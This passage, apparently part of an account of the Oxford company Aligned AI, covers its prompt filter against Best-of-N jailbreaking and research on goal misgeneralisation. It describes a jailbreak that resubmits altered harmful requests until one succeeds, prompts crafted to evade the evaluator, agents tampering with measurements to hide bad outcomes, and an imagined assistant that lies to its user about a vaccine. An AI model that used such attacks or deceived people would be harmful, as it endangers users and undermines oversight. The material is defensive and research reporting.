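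Kahn wrote that saving her would have required "zero shot" learning, in which an AI finds the right objective the first time it meets unfamiliar data. Armstrong had named this as the company's goal. ACE was far from that goal in CoinRun, where the agent had to explore new levels, get a person's answer and train further.

### Advice on manipulation

The founders also tried to influence the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, while the EU was still negotiating it. In March 2023 they wrote an article with two co-authors for the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) warned that algorithms sometimes "hack" people's preferences and change the person.

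The concern is closely related to Armstrong's early work. An AI that has to satisfy someone's preferences can either satisfy the ones they have or change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. If the AI is judged only by how satisfied the person seems from their later behaviour, both methods get the same score.

The Act the EU adopted in 2024 bans certain harmful uses of "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", whereas the European Commission's 2021 draft mentioned only subliminal techniques. Many groups had asked for broader wording, so the change is not evidence that this article had any effect. London Futurists credit Gorman with advising the EU, the United Nations, the OECD and the UK Parliament, but do not say what she recommended or what came of it.

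### Screening prompts again in 2025

The CoinRun paper contained no promise to release ACE, and Daniels and colleagues published the 2025 version as academic research, not as a product. The company's other technical paper from early 2025 revisited the 2022 prompt filter.

In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025), Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues tested an improved filter against an automated attack described in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). The attack repeatedly submits a harmful request with small random changes to the text until one version succeeds.

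The defence assesses each version before it reaches the chatbot. A second language model, the evaluator, looks for anything that could be dangerous to answer or that might be an attempt to trick the chatbot. It now explains its reasoning before it answers yes or no, as the commenter had recommended in 2022. The program puts the same question to the evaluator $N$ times, adds 2 points for every "yes" and subtracts 1 for every "no". If $y$ of the answers are "yes", the total is

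$$2y - (N - y) = 3y - N$$

The program blocks the prompt if the total is positive, which happens when more than a third of the answers are "yes". With 25 evaluations, nine "yes" answers are enough to block it.

Repeating the evaluation makes an unreliable evaluator much more dependable, provided its errors are independent. If it flagged a harmful prompt only 60% of the time, the program would block that prompt 99.6% of the time by running 25 evaluations. If it wrongly flagged a harmless prompt 10% of the time, the program would block that prompt only about once in 2,000 attempts. But repetition does not help with prompts the evaluator consistently misclassifies. In one test, a version of the evaluator answered "no" to a harmful request all five times.

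Armstrong and colleagues tried two models as evaluators. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessed each prompt five times, and Meta's much smaller LLaMa-3-8B-instruct assessed each one 25 times, although 12 seemed to be enough.

| Prompts | Number | Blocked with Claude | Blocked with LLaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in plain text | 159 | 100% | 98.74% |
| Successful attacks from the original study | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
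| Successful attacks from a replication | 1,000 | 99.90% | 99.80% |
| Failed attacks from the replication | 1,000 | 99.50% | 100% |
| Other randomly altered requests | 1,590 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Ordinary requests | 250 | 0% | 0.40% |

The small model had given harmful answers to all of the successful attacks in the replication, but when used as an evaluator it blocked 998 of the same 1,000 prompts. A model can evidently classify a request as dangerous and still comply with it when used as an assistant. This finding is useful because companies can add such a filter without buying a more powerful model.

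Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the filter makes this kind of attack about 500 times harder. In their replication, they made 5,000 altered versions of each of the 159 harmful requests, and 26,946 of these 795,000 prompts succeeded against the unprotected model. A filter that stops 99.8% of these successful prompts would let about 54 through, or roughly one for every three requests. A patient attacker would therefore still succeed sometimes, unless the chatbot's provider also acted on repeated blocked attempts.

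The false alarm rates are harder to judge because the test used only 250 ordinary requests. The evaluator based on LLaMa rejected one of them and the one based on Claude rejected none, a great improvement on the filter that had rejected *Beowulf*. But the Claude evaluator's true rate could be as high as 1.46% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 14,600 prompts wrongly blocked each day on a service that handles a million ordinary prompts daily.

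A larger gap in the evidence is that the test prompts were selected for their effect on the chatbot, not designed to get past the evaluator. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the two aims conflict, because a prompt has to be clear enough for the chatbot to follow but obscure enough for the evaluator to miss. This is plausible for scrambled text, which looks suspicious in itself. LLaMa missed two of the 159 plain requests but none of the 1,045 scrambled prompts from the original study. However, the readers who got past the 2022 filter had written their prompts with the evaluator in mind, and the results for random alterations don't show how well the new filter would catch prompts like theirs.

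Outsiders can find out because the company released the code, which makes the 2025 defence its best documented product. It is also the product furthest from the founding plan. Armstrong and Gorman started the company to solve value extrapolation, which they considered almost sufficient for alignment, but the defence contains no method for extending a concept. Its designers describe danger in one sentence and rely on an existing language model to apply the word to new cases. The filter works to the extent that ordinary training has taught the model what people mean by danger, which is close to what Rohin Shah argued against Armstrong in 2021.

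The paper fits the commercial half of the plan better. Gorman had wanted safety methods to reach developers outside the leading laboratories, and a cheap filter with public code can reach them. It is less clear how giving the filter away would pay for research on harder problems.

### Whether the company is still operating

In August 2025 the company announced on Bluesky "AI Chaperones", a framework for detecting and preventing parasocial relationships, the one-sided attachments people can form with chatbots. Like the prompt filter, it uses an existing language model to monitor conversations. That autumn the company used the account to promote *Demystifying Technology*, a podcast hosted by its CEO, Rebecca Gorman, which covered AI companions and the secrecy of technology companies. The account's latest known activity is a post on 11 November 2025 about OpenAI's spending commitments.

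Armstrong published his *Value generalisation Theory of Change* in 2026. In September 2026, EnSpire Oxford's website still described his co-founder Gorman as the company's chief executive, but the interview there is undated and may describe an earlier situation.

Official records are older, dating from May 2024, when Companies House listed Aligned AI Limited as active, with a registered office in Thame, near Oxford. The latest accounts it had filed at that point ran to the end of 2022, and the next were due by 30 September 2024. "Active" means that a company legally exists and isn't being wound up, even if it has no sales. Small British companies have also been allowed to leave the profit and loss account out of their public filings, so later accounts might not show revenue. As of October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the company is still trading.

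In July 2026 a Salt Lake City company also called Aligned AI announced that its consumer assistant had come out least biased in a benchmark on faith and ethics (Aligned AI, 2026). The company launched its product that summer and has no apparent connection with the one in Oxford, but its news can be mistaken for activity by the Oxford company.

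## Other attempts to resolve ambiguous goals, 2024 to 2026

While Aligned AI kept ACE private, other researchers worked on the same failure. Some let the agent earn true rewards in unusual levels or ask an expert for help. Others had people name the feature that matters, or tried to predict which goal an agent would learn.

### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels had been enough to greatly improve CoinRun agents. A developer who doesn't suspect that the coin's position matters can't do this on purpose, but a varied training environment may contain a few such levels by chance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied how to use these levels most effectively.

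Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still lose a good deal of the intended reward. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and one level in 100 is distinguishing, an agent that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most 0.01 on average. Training rarely finds the perfect policy, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this agent. They prove that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

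Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning those where it falls furthest short of the best policy. A second algorithm, the adversary, looks for these levels. If a mouse in a maze has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is somewhere else. The adversary keeps choosing those levels until the mouse learns to go for the cheese. In theory, a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret will earn within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any other mix of levels from the same environment.

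Real adversaries only approximate the one in the proof, so the researchers tested several in three grid games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner of the maze, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the keys and chests game. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the agents pursued the proxy goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the corner game, and some worked at lower shares.

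The strongest method made edited copies of useful levels and used a solver written for each game to calculate the best possible score. It worked at every share above zero that the researchers tried. Developers seldom have such a solver, so a practical version has to estimate the best possible score from the agent's highest score so far in that level. With this estimate, the method did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. The distinguishing levels in that game had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent seldom got a high score by chance, and the estimate understated its regret.

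This method works even if nobody knows the proxy goal in advance. But the agent must be able to train in the distinguishing levels and receive a correct reward there, which the ACE agent did without. If the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary can help only if its edits can create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels instead of trusting the reward, which would bring their approach much closer to Armstrong's.

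### Asking an expert during the level

An agent that can't get rewards in new levels might still be able to get advice. Trinh and colleagues trained one CoinRun agent with the coin at the right-hand end of each level. They trained another with coins in random places to stand in for a human expert. They ran the first agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At any step, it could ask the expert to choose its action.

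At first, the agent asked whenever it was unsure what to do next. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty. All five increased the number of coins the agent got, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked mostly at the wall on the far right, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin. The husky classifier has the same problem when it is confident about a husky on sand.

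Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual a scene is compared with the training scenes. This worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal features rather than the raw image, but only about as well as asking the expert equally often at random moments. They attribute this to random requests bringing in the expert early in the level, before the agent has had time to go wrong.

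To find out how much improvement was possible, they trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the other methods, though such training would be impossible in a real deployment. The policy that used the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that used the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, because coins were often on them. The difference between the two policies is the main evidence that the agent's features leave out the coin.

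The expert supplies much more information than the person in the ACE experiment, who chose once between two candidate goals. If a level takes 200 steps and the agent asks for help at 10% of them, the expert chooses 20 actions in that level. The agent's goal stays the same, so it needs help again in the next level. However, ACE first had to produce the two candidates, and its agent trained further in the new levels, while the mentored agent needed no further training.

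### Naming the right feature

With a language model, a person can say in words which feature of the data matters. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) takes this approach, and one of its datasets is a text version of the huskies and lions. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset's designers selected examples so that the genre of the text also predicts the answer. Government texts tend to contain contradictions, for instance, and in travel texts one sentence tends to follow from the other. If $S$ is the genre, $Y$ is the answer and $y_s$ is the answer tied to genre $s$, then

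$$P(Y = y_s \mid S = s) = \rho$$

When $\rho = 1$, a model can get every answer right from the genre without comparing the sentences. When $\rho = \tfrac{1}{3}$ and the other two answers are equally common, the genre doesn't help predict the answer.

Someone who suspects that the model is relying on genre can tell it to ignore genre. This requires more knowledge than ACE required of a person, because people often recognise the right feature when they see it but wouldn't have thought to name the wrong one. For example, few developers would have told an image classifier to ignore chest drains before someone noticed that it was detecting them.

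### Predicting a goal from the training history

A developer could also try to predict which goal an agent will end up with. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first. They tested 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair.

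The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in the training required this. For the 108 agents trained without irrelevant objects in the maze, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with their yellow gem and red line, so this may not be a general rule. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

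Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, describes an agent's preferences with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the model. The network itself has 4.8 million. Each object has a list $\phi$ of zeros and ones that records its features. A matrix $S$ represents how quickly the network learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one with another. If the agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on a goal $\phi^{(g)}$, the value it gives to another object $\phi'$ is approximately

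$$V \, \frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{T}\phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi^{(g)} \rVert^2}$$

where $V$ is the value of the goal itself. The higher an object's value, the more likely the agent is to choose it.

For example, suppose the entry in $S$ is 2 for each shape and 1 for each colour, and the network doesn't confuse any features. After training on red crosses, the agent gives a black cross a value of $4V/5$ and a red ring only $V/5$. If the developer then trains it on black crosses, only $V/5$ remains to be learned, so the colour black gains $V/25$, compared with $V/5$ in an untrained agent. Brown and Young observed this effect in their agents, which learned much less about a new feature when the second goal shared its other feature with the first.

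When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the method may not yet fully capture the effects of order. They used one kind of network in one kind of maze and trained each agent only once. They also knew which features could matter because they had designed the objects. In a less artificial task, someone would first have to find those features, which is the step that ACE is meant to automate.

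### What each approach needs, and who has used ACE

| Approach | Extra information | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-based training | True rewards in distinguishing levels | Trains it towards the intended goal |
| Help from a mentor | An expert's actions, whenever the agent asks | Corrects single actions but leaves the goal unchanged |
| Feature specification | A person's statement of which feature matters | Steers the model towards that feature |
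| Latent policy gradients | The training history, and tests of similarly trained agents | None; it predicts the agent's preferences |
| ACE in CoinRun | Images from 50 levels without rewards, and one human choice | Retrains it on the chosen goal |

The scores in these studies don't show which approach is best, because the studies used different tasks and different kinds of help. Even Trinh and colleagues, who also used CoinRun, gave their agent a kind of help that the ACE agent didn't have.

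As of October 2026, no outside group is known to have replicated Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun result or built on ACE. Trinh and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and Brown and Young all cite Langosco and colleagues' original work on goal misgeneralisation, but none cites ACE. Trinh and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, they were the first to study whether asking an expert for help in unfamiliar situations could reduce goal misgeneralisation. The ACE agent had consulted a person a year earlier, but about which goal was right rather than what to do next.

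Secrecy probably explains much of this. But the 2025 paper by Daniels and colleagues, which ended the secrecy, doesn't cite the CoinRun experiment either, even though four of the five people who ran the experiment co-wrote the paper. The team tested ACE on images and text and did not return to agents. No known work has since developed the idea of using diversification to find reward functions.

### Whether a more capable AI would resolve the ambiguity itself

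A commenter on the 2023 announcement thought the problem would largely disappear as AI improved. In the commenter's view, an AI becomes extremely dangerous at about the point where it can reliably do science, because it can then improve itself. But doing science requires noticing when concepts have splintered and finding experiments that distinguish between rival hypotheses. An AI with these skills that found a coin in the middle of a level would see that "get the coin" and "go right" both fit its past rewards. It would give them roughly equal odds, then try each or ask a person until it was reasonably sure. An AI without these skills would be much less dangerous, unless it had superhuman powers of persuasion or someone gave it control of weapons.

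Trying each goal wouldn't have worked in the CoinRun experiment because the new levels gave no rewards, so both attempts would have had the same result. The AI would have had to ask or rely on what it knew about people.

Asking can also mislead. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels supplied by a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the agent could learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Suppose the agent considers both possibilities and asks about code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The engineer answers that the code is correct, which seems to confirm that the task is to predict the engineer's labels. The agent would do better to ask which kind of label the engineer wants it to predict. ACE's question in CoinRun was of this more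 useful kind, since the person chose between goals.

A more basic reply to the commenter is that an AI can recognise the intended goal without pursuing it. It can learn what its developers wanted by running experiments and asking questions, but if training has given it the goal of going right, it has no reason to act on what it learns. The commenter's AI is already trying to find out what its goal should be, so its designers must have made it care about the answer, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

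*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells an imagined case in which an assistant understands what its user wants but acts against the user's interests. The assistant schedules the user's meetings and has learned to arrange them in restaurants. It continues to do so when this is bad for the user, and it gets the user to agree by lying about how well a vaccine works. The user then falls ill. The lie is effective because the assistant understands that the user wants to stay healthy, so a better understanding of people would make this assistant more dangerous. The case shows that such an AI is possible, but not that one is likely.

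In 2025, Daniels and colleagues tested part of this dispute in an experiment on language models. In measurement tampering detection, a model learns from measurements of whether an agent's actions had a good outcome. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted examples, but in the other, harder examples the agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. "Predict the outcome" and "predict the measurements" therefore fit the trusted examples equally well. ACE had to separate them using the harder examples, which it treated as unlabelled.

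The researchers used two small language models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a different task. They scored each method by how often it would rank a real good outcome above a faked one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method was a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal features for signs of tampering. It scored 0.985 and 0.961. ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe on one task. On the other, it scored lower than the probe but substantially higher than the simpler methods. ACE used less information, because it ignored the separate measurements in the harder examples. However, the researchers set its lower bound on the mix rate at 10%, and about 10% of the harder examples were fakes, a figure that a developer might not know.

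These results partly support the commenter, since even small language models could learn to tell the intended outcome from a faked measurement. They also partly support the reply, because the trusted examples alone didn't determine which of the two a model would predict, and the researchers needed special methods to separate them. But the models only made predictions and had no goal to act on, so the experiment can't show whether a model that recognises what people want will also do it.

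A direct test would compare a model's description of what its user wanted with what the model then does on the same task. The commenter's optimism would look justified if the two matched more closely in more capable models. But if models described the intended goal correctly and still pursued another one, a better way of generating candidate goals wouldn't help, because the right goal would already be among the candidates.
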